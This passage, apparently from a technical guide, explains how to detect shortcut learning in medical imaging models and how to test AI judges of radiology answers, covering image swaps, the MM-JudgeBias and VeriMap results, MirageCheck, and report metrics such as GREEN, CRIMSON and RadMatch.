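If a team can't edit a cue convincingly, it can compare the model's accuracy in patients with and without the cue, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did for drains. The usual summary is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy among the groups defined by cue and disease.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* gives a real example of the two-by-two table. The researchers trained a classifier on 1,152 X-rays in which every X-ray with a pneumothorax showed a drain and no other X-ray did. They tested it on 100 patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain status. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same classifier trained on balanced groups. With 25 patients in a group, one more correct answer raises that group's accuracy by four points, so a hospital would need a larger sample to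 compare two good products.

Such a comparison requires someone to suspect the cue first, but automatic methods can search for failing groups without a suspected cue. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) describes several, including GEORGE and Domino. These methods group images that have similar embeddings (the list of numbers that a network computes for each image). The team testing the model then looks for groups with unusually many errors, and a radiologist examines those images to work out what they share. With dozens of groups, a few will look bad by chance, so the team should confirm any failing group on patients whose images were not used in the search.

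Cajas and colleagues also compared 13 automatic detectors of possible shortcuts. Three flagged a shortcut in every artificial dataset that contained no cue. Requiring at least seven of the 12 detectors used on artificial data to agree removed these false positives, but would also have missed the weakest real cue, which only five detectors flagged. Most of these methods test only whether a patient's sex, age or race can be read from the embedding, not whether the model uses it.

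### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

Shortcut testing tries to separate encoding from use. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, wanted a test for attributes such as age, which can be real evidence of disease as well as a shortcut. They count an effect of age as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. The test has four steps:

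1. Train the network to detect the disease and predict the patient's age at the same time.
2. Repeat this with different settings, some of which push the shared layers to encode age more strongly and others less. Brown and colleagues used 25 settings and five random starts, which gave 125 models.
3. Freeze each model's layers and measure how accurately a simple predictor can read age from them.
4. Check whether the models that encode age more strongly are also less fair, meaning that their error rates vary more with age.

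They ran this on chest X-rays showing fluid around the lungs, then changed the training data to strengthen or remove the link with age. They also tested a skin model on acne. The table shows the correlation between the error in predicting age and the model's unfairness. A larger error means the model encodes age more weakly, so a negative correlation means that models became fairer as they encoded less about age.

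| Finding and training data | Difference in average age, with and without the finding | Correlation | Shortcut detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, balanced data | Close to zero | 0.116 | No |
| Fluid, original data | 3.1 years | −0.224 | Yes |
| Fluid, biased data | 11.2 years | −0.668 | Yes |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | No |

How well a model encoded age would have been a poor guide to whether it used age as a shortcut. Among models that could predict age to within about nine years, error rates varied by 1.6% per decade of life in those trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on biased data. The biased models also had a slightly higher average AUC than the original ones (0.901 against 0.882), so choosing by AUC would have favored models that relied on the shortcut.

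The acne model encoded age strongly and was much less sensitive in older patients, but changing the encoding did not significantly affect this difference in sensitivity. Brown and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as that acne may look different in older people or be labeled less accurately. However, the evidence against a shortcut is not strong. The correlation for acne (*p* = 0.075) is only slightly weaker than the one for fluid in the original data (*p* = 0.016), although only the fluid correlation meets the usual threshold for significance.

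A hospital can't run this test on a finished product, because the test requires the training data and 125 rounds of training. The hospital can ask the developer for the results, but these will describe the training method rather than the exact model on sale. They will show whether a shortcut exists but won't measure how much harm it does.

### Detectors for cues that cover the whole image

Contrast and sharpness are properties of the whole image, so there is no single region to erase. A team can instead use detector models like those of Zhang and colleagues to check the dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it.

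A detector might respond to disease by accident, so the researchers ran two tests on each one. The first used X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19 from one health system, taken at the same hospitals in the same months. The detectors should not be able to separate these groups, and their AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56. In the second test, the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of one group's images, and the detectors separated the groups perfectly. Five network designs gave similar results. The first test requires a dataset free of the cue, which may be hard to guarantee.

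The detectors can also check generated images. Zhang and colleagues compared real normal X-rays with synthetic ones from RoentGen, the generator that RoentMod uses for its edits. The contrast detector had an AUC of 0.05, so it separated the two almost perfectly but in the reverse order. An assistant might therefore change its answer because of a generated image's contrast rather than the intended edit. To check this, the team can instruct the generator to change nothing and see whether the assistant's answers stay the same.

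A detector shows only that a model could learn the cue from a dataset. To test whether a particular assistant did, the team can alter the contrast of its X-rays and ask the assistant the same questions again.

### Looking inside the model

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by its estimated influence on the output. It is quick to make and can reveal an obvious fault, such as a bright spot over a hospital's marker. It can't separate a drain from the lung behind it, because both occupy the same pixels, and it is poorly suited to contrast and sharpness, which have no location. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) notes, citing earlier work, that different mapping methods can disagree substantially about the same medical model.

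Muhumuza and Kalenzi looked for the part of a network that responds to text on X-rays. They used a vision transformer, which passes information between patches of an image through components called attention heads. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays (62%), one of the network's 144 heads had more than twice as much average attention on the top-left corner, where hospitals often print text, as on the centre.

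When the corner was filled in with realistic texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by an average of 52% in the 123 affected X-rays and barely changed in the others. This is good evidence that the head responds to whatever is printed in the corner.

The head's response to text isn't evidence that the text affects a diagnosis. The network was trained on everyday photographs, not X-rays, so it could not have learned that the text predicts disease. The head probably responds to small areas of high contrast. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi disabled it in a network trained to diagnose chest X-rays, 4.9% of predictions changed for the affected X-rays and 5.2% for the others (*p* = 0.340). Disabling two more heads along with it also produced no significant difference between the groups (*p* = 0.532).

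They conclude that the network stores the text signal in many places, so removing a few attention heads can't reveal it. But the results fit equally well with a classifier that ignores the text. Erasing the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would distinguish the two explanations without access to the heads.

A more detailed method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as a tube or a rib. *Shaping & Monitoring* applied a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features to a chest X-ray encoder and kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without. Claude Opus 5.5 then looked at the five X-rays on which each feature was most active, with the active areas highlighted, and scored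 the feature from 0 to 10.

The researchers used two prompts. In the first, they said that every pneumothorax in the training data came with a drain and asked for tubes and lines, which yielded 24 features. In the second, they asked for anything that isn't itself evidence of a pneumothorax, which yielded 38 features, 18 of them also in the first set. The 20 new features included heart-monitor leads, burned-in text and the black border of the image.

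A label for a feature doesn't show that the classifier relies on it, so the researchers retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on the flagged features. In several versions, worst-group accuracy matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced training, which is much stronger evidence than the labels alone. The procedure still used human knowledge of the drains, because the researchers chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on 100 other patients with drain labels.

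### When an AI judge decides what is spurious

Using a language model to sort cues saves a radiologist hours of work, but it can make the audit circular. A judge that shares the assistant's reliance on drains would label the drain feature as evidence, so the audit would miss the shortcut it was meant to find. Listing the known cues in the prompt avoids this error, but then the result mostly shows that the judge can recognise items on a list. The second prompt in *Shaping & Monitoring* did not mention drains, but it still gave medical devices, image borders and burned-in text as examples.

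In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) measured how often such verdicts are right. They trained a classifier to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. "L" or "R" markers appeared on 50% of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. Software divided each saliency map into seven coloured regions. A vision-language model described what each region covered and whether it was relevant, and a language model turned the description into a yes or no.

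| Model making the verdict | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 87% |
| Qwen3 | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% |

*LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* defines verdict accuracy in two incompatible ways. In the main text, it is the share of regions flagged as spurious that contain part of a marker. In the supplement, it is the share of regions containing a marker that the models flagged. An audit needs both figures, because a judge could score 100% on the first by flagging only the most obvious marker, or 100% on the second by flagging every region.

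The supplement also includes the prompts, which told the model that the letters R and L are spurious and usually appear at the edges of the image. GPT-5's perfect score therefore shows that it can find a letter it was told to look for, but it is little evidence that the model can find cues nobody has listed, which are the ones a team most needs help with. Eighteen data scientists familiar with medical imaging agreed with the choice of regions 88% of the time, but none of them were radiologists.

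Using GPT-4o's verdicts to correct the classifier raised its worst-group accuracy from 3% to 19% and barely changed its average accuracy across the groups. The corrected classifier still got about four in five cases in the worst group wrong.

Before using a judge for this, a team can test it on a cue that the prompt doesn't mention. The team can add a small mark to most of the diseased images in a training set, train a simple classifier on that set, and count how often the judge flags the mark and how often it flags real signs of disease. A radiologist should also label a sample of the features without seeing the judge's verdicts. The team can then run the editing test on any cue that the judge or the radiologist flags, to check whether it changes the assistant's answers.

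## Testing a judge that sees the image

An image swap can test an AI judge as well as an assistant. The team keeps the question and the assistant's answer fixed, changes the image, and asks the judge to score the answer again. Suppose the answer reports a pneumothorax and the X-ray shows one, so the judge gives it a high score. If the team then substitutes an X-ray of healthy lungs, the same answer is wrong and the score should fall.

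The team needs a control for the judge, as it does for the assistant. It makes a harmless change, such as slightly brightening the X-ray, and checks that the judge's score stays the same.

*Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict version of the swap. It pairs a sentence from a radiology report with two matched chest X-rays that have opposite labels for the finding in that sentence. The judge should accept the sentence for one X-ray and reject it for the other. The judge's score, *Y*, is the percentage of true sentences accepted plus the percentage of false sentences rejected, minus 100. The swap specificity premium for assistants is calculated the same way.

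Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 16.1 when it was given the sentence and the X-ray and reasoned step by step. It wrongly rejected 18.6% of the true sentences and accepted about 65% of the false ones. The test was hard for this model because the researchers kept only sentences that it had accepted without an image.

Pairs can also show whether a judge relies on a particular cue. The invented judge from hospital A accepts "pneumothorax" whenever it sees a chest drain. The team can pair an X-ray that shows a pneumothorax and no drain with one that shows a drain and no pneumothorax. This judge gets both wrong every time, so its *Y* is 0 + 0 − 100 = −100. A clearly negative score on such pairs suggests that the judge relies on the cue, whereas a score near 0 may simply mean that it ignores the image.

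### Nine changes and two scores

In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) report the broadest test of image-reading judges. They gave 26 models 1,804 items, most with a question, an image and an answer, and asked for a score from 1 to 10. They then changed the input in one of nine ways and asked again. Five of the changes remove or contradict something the judge needs, so the score should fall. The other four should not affect the score.

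| Change to the input | The score should | Average result (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Black image instead of the real one | Fall | 0.287 |
| Question removed | Fall | 0.317 |
| Black image and no question | Fall | 0.547 |
| Unrelated question | Fall | 0.976 |
| Unrelated image | Fall | 0.516 |
| Accurate description of the image added to the question | Hold | 0.856 |
| Unrelated image added to a text-only task | Hold | 0.905 |
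| Image altered without changing its meaning | Hold | 0.835 |
| Question or keywords printed on the image | Hold | 0.874 |

The results in the first five rows are values of Bias-Deviation (BD), and those in the last four are values of Bias-Conformity (BC). If *y* is the original score, *ŷ* the score after the change and *S* the top of the scale, then

$$\text{BD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max(y-\hat{y},\,0)}{y-1}\;\middle|\;y>1\right], \qquad \text{BC} = \mathbb{E}\left[1-\frac{|y-\hat{y}|}{\max(y-1,\;S-y)}\right],$$

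where E is the average over the test items. BD is the fall in the score as a share of the largest fall possible. If a judge gives an answer 9 with the image and 8 with a black rectangle, BD is (9 − 8) / (9 − 1) = 1/8 = 0.125. If the score drops to 1, BD is 1. BC measures how little the score moves in either direction, so a drop from 9 to 8 after a harmless change gives 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

Neither BD nor BC means much without the other. BD counts falls in score but ignores rises, so a judge that picked every score at random would have a BD of 0.30, slightly above the real judges' average for the black image. Its low BC of 0.53 would reveal the problem. A judge that gave every answer an 8 would have a perfect BC of 1 but a BD of 0.

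### How much judges differ

| Judge | Black image (BD) | Unrelated image (BD) | Black image, no question (BD) | Harmless alteration (BC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.988 | 0.889 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.917 | 0.842 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.596 | 0.822 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.200 | 0.867 |
| LLaVA-Critic, 72B | 0.147 | 0.250 | 0.373 | 0.931 |
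| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.160 | 0.138 | 0.887 |

If every original score had been 9, the black image would have lowered an answer's score by about 7.3 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and 1.5 points with GPT-5.1. Harmless alterations would have changed GPT-5.1's scores by about 1.1 points on average, so removing the whole image affected its scores only slightly more than changes that should not matter.

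A fall of 1.5 points would also leave many answers above a pass mark of 7, so the team should record whether the verdict changes as well as whether the score moves. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues found a similar pattern in MedGemma when they swapped X-rays but left the report in the prompt. The model's relative preference for "yes" or "no" shifted noticeably in 32% of trials, but its answer changed in fewer than 5%.

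Nearly all the judges marked an answer down when it came with an unrelated question, a mismatch they could detect from the text alone. The low results for a missing question are less worrying, since a full answer often reveals the question. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge on the black image, scored only 0.278 there.

Larger models were not reliably better. LLaVA-Critic, a model trained specifically to judge, did worse on the black image with 72 billion parameters than with 7 billion (0.147 against 0.238). Reasoning before scoring usually helped. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 0.113 to 0.391 on the black image, but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.336 to 0.177. A prompt that made the judge inspect the question, image and answer in turn slightly raised GPT-5 mini's average over all nine tests, from 0.612 to 0.645.

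One objection is that a judge with no image has nothing to score, so any number it gives is arbitrary. Lee, Park and Im repeated the test with three judges and allowed them to answer "not applicable". The judges chose this for 6.5% to 26% of the items, and their overall results on the rest were slightly worse than before. A clinical judge should decline to score when the image is missing, so its prompt should offer that option.

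Harmless changes can affect verdicts more than these BC values suggest. In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), thirteen judges labelled 200 sentences, each containing a phrase with both a literal and a figurative meaning. They were told to decide from the sentence alone. Adding a picture of the correct meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding a picture of the wrong one changed 19.4%. Where the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of those labels had moved towards the meaning shown. The judges reacted to the presence of an image and hardly at all to its content. A change in verdict after an image swap is therefore weak evidence that the judge used the new image's content, unless the change is in the right direction.

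*MM-JudgeBias* is a general benchmark, not a clinical one, and newer models have succeeded both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, so a hospital should not choose a judge from this table. The spread in results is still useful because it shows that capable models released within months of each other behaved in opposite ways, and no one could have predicted from their general reputations which model would behave which way.

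### Judges of medical answers

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on medical images. Its audit, VeriMap, covers six open models and five sets of medical questions. Each model first answered a question. Then, in a fresh conversation, it received the image, the question and its own answer, and had to call the answer correct or incorrect without a reference answer.

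On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. Their balanced accuracy, the mean of their accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers, was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy | Odds ratio for its own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 46% | 58.8% | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 56% | 56.9% | 3.17 |
| Lingshu, 7B | 67% | 56.7% | 2.32 |
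| MedGemma 1.5, 4B | 77% | 52.9% | 8.53 |
| Gemma 4, E4B | 87% | 53.2% | 5.38 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision, 7B | 92% | 52.7% | 4.36 |

In a smaller comparison, five models accepted wrong answers about medical images 22 to 34 percentage points more often than wrong answers about everyday images. The two kinds of question differ in many ways, so the medical content may not be the cause. Even so, a good result on a general benchmark could easily overstate how well a judge will do on X-rays.

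The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which each of the six models judged the wrong answers of all six without being told which model had written them. The odds ratio is the odds that a judge accepts its own wrong answer divided by the odds that it accepts another model's, adjusted for how lenient the judge is and how plausible each model's wrong answers are. A judge that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept 78% of its own if its odds ratio were 2.32, and 93% if it were 8.53.

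One possible explanation is that language models often prefer their own writing. Lee, Park and Im also found that judges tended to give their own answers higher scores. But a model may instead misread the image the same way when it answers and when it judges. To separate the two explanations, Jin and colleagues compared how much the judges favoured their own right and wrong answers. They favoured both, but on average the preference was 7.1 points stronger for the wrong ones. This difference was clear in only three of the six models, so some general self-preference probably contributes.

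A hospital should not let a model check its own answers, because a model is more lenient towards its own errors than towards other models' errors. A judge from another model family avoids this extra leniency, though it may still be lenient towards errors from any model.

The errors also persist after repeated checking. In one experiment, the answering model could revise its answer over five rounds, each time after seeing the judge's verdict and explanation. Depending on the question set, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the judge's approval, while only 1.5% to 5.9% had been corrected. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 41.2% to 38.6%.

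### Why hiding the answer or looking harder doesn't help

A judge that checks a proposed answer by solving the problem afresh will usually repeat a mistake and so accept the wrong answer. The method hides the proposed answer because seeing it might bias the judge, then compares the two results. When Jin and colleagues tried this on answers they knew to be wrong, the model repeated the error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. In a follow-up check of about 1,500 such cases, it found the right answer in only 8.3%.

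The researchers also tested whether the judges were using the image enough by replacing each image with the most similar one from the same question set. The judges kept 66.4% of their mistaken approvals and 70.4% of their correct ones. About a third of the approvals disappeared, so the judges did respond to the image, but wrong answers were hardly more likely than right ones to lose approval. The similar image may have shown the same disease, so this test is less decisive than one with matched pairs.

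A more direct test used images on which experts had marked the relevant region. Neither drawing a box around that region nor cropping the image to it measurably improved the judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

In another experiment, the researchers told the judges the fact that settled the question. For example, when a question asked whether a marked region lay to the left or right of the middle of the image, the prompt gave the region's exact horizontal position. Correct verdicts rose from 48% of attempts to 57%. When the prompt instead gave the vertical position, which was true but irrelevant, 44% were correct. The relevant fact helped, but the judges still got many verdicts wrong with the answer available in the prompt, so misreading the image can't be their only problem.

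### MirageCheck

The remedy that Jin and colleagues propose, MirageCheck, replaces the general question "is this answer correct?" with a narrow question about the image. It applies only to answers that the judge has already accepted. Suppose the assistant says that a pneumothorax is on the patient's left. The same model first answers the question again without seeing that answer, and this time says "right". Three stages follow:

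1. **Contrast.** The model sees both answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question that would separate them, such as "On which side is there a gap between the lung and the chest wall?"
2. **Measure.** In a fresh conversation, the model sees the image and this question but neither answer. It records what it sees.
3. **Bind.** The model receives the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which came from the assistant, and picks the one that the observation supports. If this is not the assistant's answer, the judge withdraws its approval.

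The second answer determines what to look for but does not count as a vote. The table compares MirageCheck's results with those of other methods, averaged over the five question sets.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 72.9% | 55.5% |
| Solve again without the answer, then compare | 89.6% | 52.6% |
| Strengthen the image's influence (CausalLens) | 64.0% | 55.0% |
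| Strengthen the image's influence (ClearSight) | 63.2% | 54.9% |
| Describe the image before seeing the answer (SGV) | 58.9% | 57.8% |
| MirageCheck | 39.5% | 61.2% |

The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper breaks down the same experiment in two ways, and the averages differ when they should be identical. When the results are averaged by question set, MirageCheck's rate of accepting wrong answers is 19.4 points lower than that of SGV, its closest competitor. When they are averaged by model, the gap is 14.6 points, the figure given in the paper's summary. The plain judge's 71.0% also comes from the breakdown by model.

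MirageCheck also rejects more right answers. On the PMC-VQA question set, it cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 72.5% to 40.3% but raised the share of right answers rejected from 14.8% to 31.4%. At those rates, if an assistant gave 600 right and 400 wrong answers, the plain judge would approve 801 of them, of which 36% would be wrong. With MirageCheck, it would approve 573, of which 28% would be wrong.

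MirageCheck raised balanced accuracy by almost eight points, whereas withdrawing the same number of approvals at random lowered it by a point, so strictness alone doesn't explain the improvement. The extra computation doesn't explain it either. MirageCheck needed an average of 9.17 model requests per answer, but in a comparison where it accepted 56% of the wrong answers, a majority vote of nine plain verdicts accepted 76%.

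MirageCheck did not improve every result. On MedXpert-QA, the set of exam questions, its balanced accuracy was slightly below the plain judge's (51.8% against 52.0%). In the five-round experiment, it reduced the share of initially wrong answers that were approved at least once from 87.7% to 42.7%, but for MedGemma that share rose on three of the five question sets.

Jin and colleagues did not test named cues such as drains. A model that has learned to treat a drain as a sign of pneumothorax might report a gap beside the lung at the Measure stage whenever the image shows a drain, and the procedure would then confirm the mistake. A team that uses MirageCheck should still run the pairs that separate the drain from the disease.

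### Agreement with doctors, and left and right

Ding and colleagues tested 32 models as judges that choose the better of two answers, and compared their choices with those of three general practitioners on 1,026 medical cases. The best model, OpenAI's o1, agreed with the doctors 68.9% of the time, while chance would give about 50%. Most models built for medicine reached about 55%, and GPT-4o only 52.1%.

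These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The benchmark also measures preference more than truth, because the doctors compared answers on six qualities, including creativity and comprehensiveness as well as accuracy. As evidence of consistency, the paper reports that at least two of the three doctors agreed on every sampled answer, but when three people choose between two options, at least two must agree. It is therefore unclear how close to 100% a perfect judge could score.

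A judge can also fail because it doesn't apply a convention that every radiologist knows. Chest X-rays normally appear as if the patient were facing the viewer, so the patient's right lung is on the left of the picture. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (*MedGround*, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether descriptions matched marked regions of medical images. They noticed that it rejected valid descriptions that mentioned left or right. After they explained the convention in the prompt, the pass rate for these items rose from 88.95% to 97.22%.

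A higher pass rate would not be an improvement if the judge had only become more lenient. The researchers did not report how the judge treated descriptions that named the wrong side. A team can test for leniency by swapping "left" and "right" in correct answers and checking that the judge rejects all of them.

For *MedGround*, three trained medical annotators also reviewed the test items that had passed all the automatic checks, including the judge's. A majority of the annotators accepted only 78% of these items. Most of the rejected items had ambiguous descriptions, particularly for microscope images full of similar cells. The acceptance rate for CT scans was higher, at 86%.

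### What should carry over to larger models

VeriMap's models are small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, and a hospital may well use a much larger judge. Larger judges should still make the laterality error when the prompt omits the convention, because the error occurred in a large commercial model and was caused by missing information, not a lack of capacity. A newer model may apply the convention without being told to, which is easy to check.

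Weak dependence on the image can also persist in large models. *MM-JudgeBias* found it in several commercial systems. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) swapped the image for an unrelated one and checked whether the model noticed. A reasoning model with 235 billion parameters noticed in only 35.6% of cases and otherwise continued as if the first image were still there. With explicit instructions from the user, detection was almost perfect, so the model could evidently see the difference but often did not look again unprompted. The test used general images and the model was not acting as a judge, so the 35.6% rate may not apply to clinical judges.

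Other models will probably also judge their own errors leniently, though not necessarily to the same degree, because a model that misreads an image once is likely to misread it again. A stronger model will make fewer such errors, but they may be harder for others to spot.

VeriMap's exact figures are untested in larger models. That includes the 71.0%, the odds ratios, the persistence of errors over five rounds and the benefit of MirageCheck. A larger model might follow the three stages more faithfully and gain more, or it might already make the comparison unprompted and gain nothing. None of the studies described here tested a current frontier judge on matched pairs of clinical images, so a hospital that wants to use such a judge has to run that test itself.

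### A minimum test set for a clinical judge

The team should test the judge, like the assistant, under the conditions in which it will be used, including the same pass mark. If the judge will receive a reference report, the team should run the pairs both with and without it.

| Test | What the team gives the judge | What a sound judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The same input twice | Gives the same verdict |
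| Matched pair | One answer with two X-rays that have opposite labels for the finding | Accepts it for one and rejects it for the other |
| Cue reversed | One answer with a diseased X-ray that lacks the cue and a healthy one that shows it | Accepts it only for the diseased X-ray |
| Missing image | An answer with no image, then with a black one | Declines to score |
| Harmless change | A slightly brighter or resized X-ray | Gives the same verdict as before |
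| Opposite answers | "Yes" and "no" for the same X-ray, in separate conversations | Accepts only one |
| Sides reversed | A correct answer with "left" and "right" exchanged | Rejects it |
| Source of the error | Wrong answers from the assistant, from other models and from people | Rejects them all equally often |

The repeat test comes first because it shows how much the verdicts vary when the input stays the same, and harmless changes should cause no more variation than that. The test with opposite answers takes the least work, since it needs no labels. Jin and colleagues ran a version of it on Phi-4, the least lenient of their six judges. They took 68 cases where Phi-4 had accepted a "yes" or a "no" and gave it the opposite answer, which it also accepted in 63 of them.

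As with the assistant's swaps, a radiologist should re-read the X-rays used in the pairs. For each finding, the team should report both the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and the share of right answers it rejects, because a single accuracy figure may not reveal that the judge approves almost everything.

When the judge grades 200 wrong answers for a finding, the margin of error on the share it accepts is at most seven percentage points. If it accepts none of 60 wrong answers, its true acceptance rate could still be as high as 5%. If *Y* is close to zero for a finding, the judge doesn't help check that finding, and a radiologist has to do it instead.

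## Testing a judge that reads only text

A text-only judge usually scores a drafted report by comparing it with a reference, the report that a radiologist wrote for the same patient. Swapping the image doesn't change the judge's inputs, so the team has to test it by varying the text and comparing its verdicts with those of clinicians.

### How the main kinds work

CheXbert labels each of 14 observations in a report, such as a pneumothorax or an enlarged heart, as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. The score measures how well the draft's labels match those of the reference report. Naming the condition is enough to earn credit, so a pneumothorax on the wrong side scores as well as one on the correct side. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (2023) points out that the usual version of the score also ignores correct negative statements.

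RadGraph turns a report into a graph of entities, such as "pneumothorax" and "left", and the relations between them. Its score, RadGraph-F1, combines how much of the draft's graph appears in the reference with how much of the reference's graph appears in the draft. This favours drafts that use the radiologist's terms. In one example from the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the answer "Cervical spondylosis" (wear in the neck) was clinically correct but scored zero because it was so terse.

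GREEN is a language model fine-tuned to compare radiology reports. According to *RadOT-Eval* (2026), it lists clinically significant errors in six categories and also gives an overall score. *Revisiting LLM Adaptation for 3D CT Report Generation* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}.$$

Repeating a correct sentence in a draft can raise this score if the model counts the finding twice. A stock phrase such as "heart size normal" can also raise it when the reference contains the same statement.

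Two successors are meant to close these gaps. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) leaves out normal findings and weights each abnormal one by its urgency, from 1 for an emergency to 0 for a harmless change. The score is the weight of the correct findings minus that of the false ones, divided by the total weight in the reference. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) extracts the findings, matches them and grades the differences in separate steps. It counts errors and gives no credit for extra text.

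A general language model can also do all of the scoring by following written instructions. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) introduced VERT, which prompts the model for error counts and an overall score. These judges can reward good writing. Li and colleagues describe studies in which judges rewarded fluent text despite factual mistakes, mistook clear organisation for completeness and treated an assertive tone as a sign of expertise.

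Baharoon and colleagues, who developed CRIMSON, wrote 30 small tests in which a judge has to rank drafts as three radiologists did. GREEN passed 10, CheXbert 8 and RadGraph 5. GREEN passed all three tests on wrong locations, while CheXbert and RadGraph failed all three. CRIMSON passed all 30, but the tests were written to reflect the principles behind it, so this is weak evidence that it would do as well elsewhere.

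### A right answer for the wrong reason

In an invented example, the assistant at hospital A reports a pneumothorax whenever it sees a chest drain. One patient's reference reads: "Left chest drain in place. Left pneumothorax. No fluid around the lungs. Heart size normal." The assistant reports the same four findings. The table shows the scores from the two formulas for this draft and three others, assuming each judge sorts the findings as its designers intended. For CRIMSON, the pneumothorax has a weight of 1, a lung nodule 0.5 and the drain 0.25.

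| Invented draft | GREEN | CRIMSON |
|---|---|---|
| All four findings, with the pneumothorax seen at the edge of the lung | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All four findings, with the pneumothorax inferred from the drain | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All four findings, plus a real nodule that the radiologist missed | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Three findings, with the pneumothorax missed | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The first two drafts contain the same words, so no judge that reads only text can tell them apart. The third draft is the most accurate of the four, but it loses marks because the nodule isn't in the reference. GREEN scores it only slightly above the draft that misses the pneumothorax. That draft gets most of its marks for mentioning the drain and two normal findings.

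Something similar may have happened in a real case that Corbière and colleagues describe. A CT model reported a tube running into the stomach of a patient who was on a breathing tube. The reference report didn't mention the stomach tube, so RadMatch counted it as an error, but the tube may have been there and the radiologist may have left it out of the report.

A text-only judge's scores can still expose the drain shortcut if the team averages them separately for patients with and without a drain. Someone should check the X-rays for drains, because a reference report may not mention them.

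Such a judge can also reveal an assistant that makes the same claim about many patients whether or not it applies to them. Corbière and colleagues found that one chest CT model, CT-CHAT, reported a partly collapsed lung in 57% of the patients whose reference mentioned one and in 49% of the others. For another model, NV-Reason-CT, the rates were 47% and 11%. An abdominal model reported that the womb had been removed in 86% of the patients whose reference described a prostate.

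### Padding and the normal report

Corbière and colleagues tested the effect of padding by adding text to 200 drafted chest X-ray reports. Repeating the whole draft raised its GREEN score by 0.08 on average. RadMatch's error count rose by only 0.02, which is compatible with no change. Adding five generic statements of normal findings lowered the GREEN score by 0.06, so stock phrases don't always help. They probably help only when the radiologist used them too.

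Many reports are mostly normal, so the researchers scored a fixed report that described every patient as normal, without using any image. On CT-RATE, a collection of chest CT scans, this report beat every model on ROUGE-L, an older score based on shared sequences of words. It scored 0.448, compared with 0.250 for NV-Reason-CT. RadMatch, however, counted fewer significant errors for NV-Reason-CT, with 1.67 per report compared with 2.11 for the fixed report.

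A team can run the same check on any text-only judge in an afternoon. If the fixed normal report scores close to the assistant, the judge's score is weak evidence of whether the assistant can read images.

### Agreement with clinicians

Developers usually validate these judges by comparing their scores with radiologists' error counts. The usual measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of draft pairs that the judge and the radiologists rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.6 means that they agree on 80% of pairs. The table shows results from *RadMatch*.

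| Kendall's τ with radiologists' error counts | ReXVal, 200 drafts | RadEvalExpert, 624 drafts | RadPref, 200 drafts | Body CT, 300 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Same language model, asked once for the number of errors | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| GREEN | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Number of words in the draft | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
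| Another radiologist | 0.81 | not reported | 0.89 | 0.69 |

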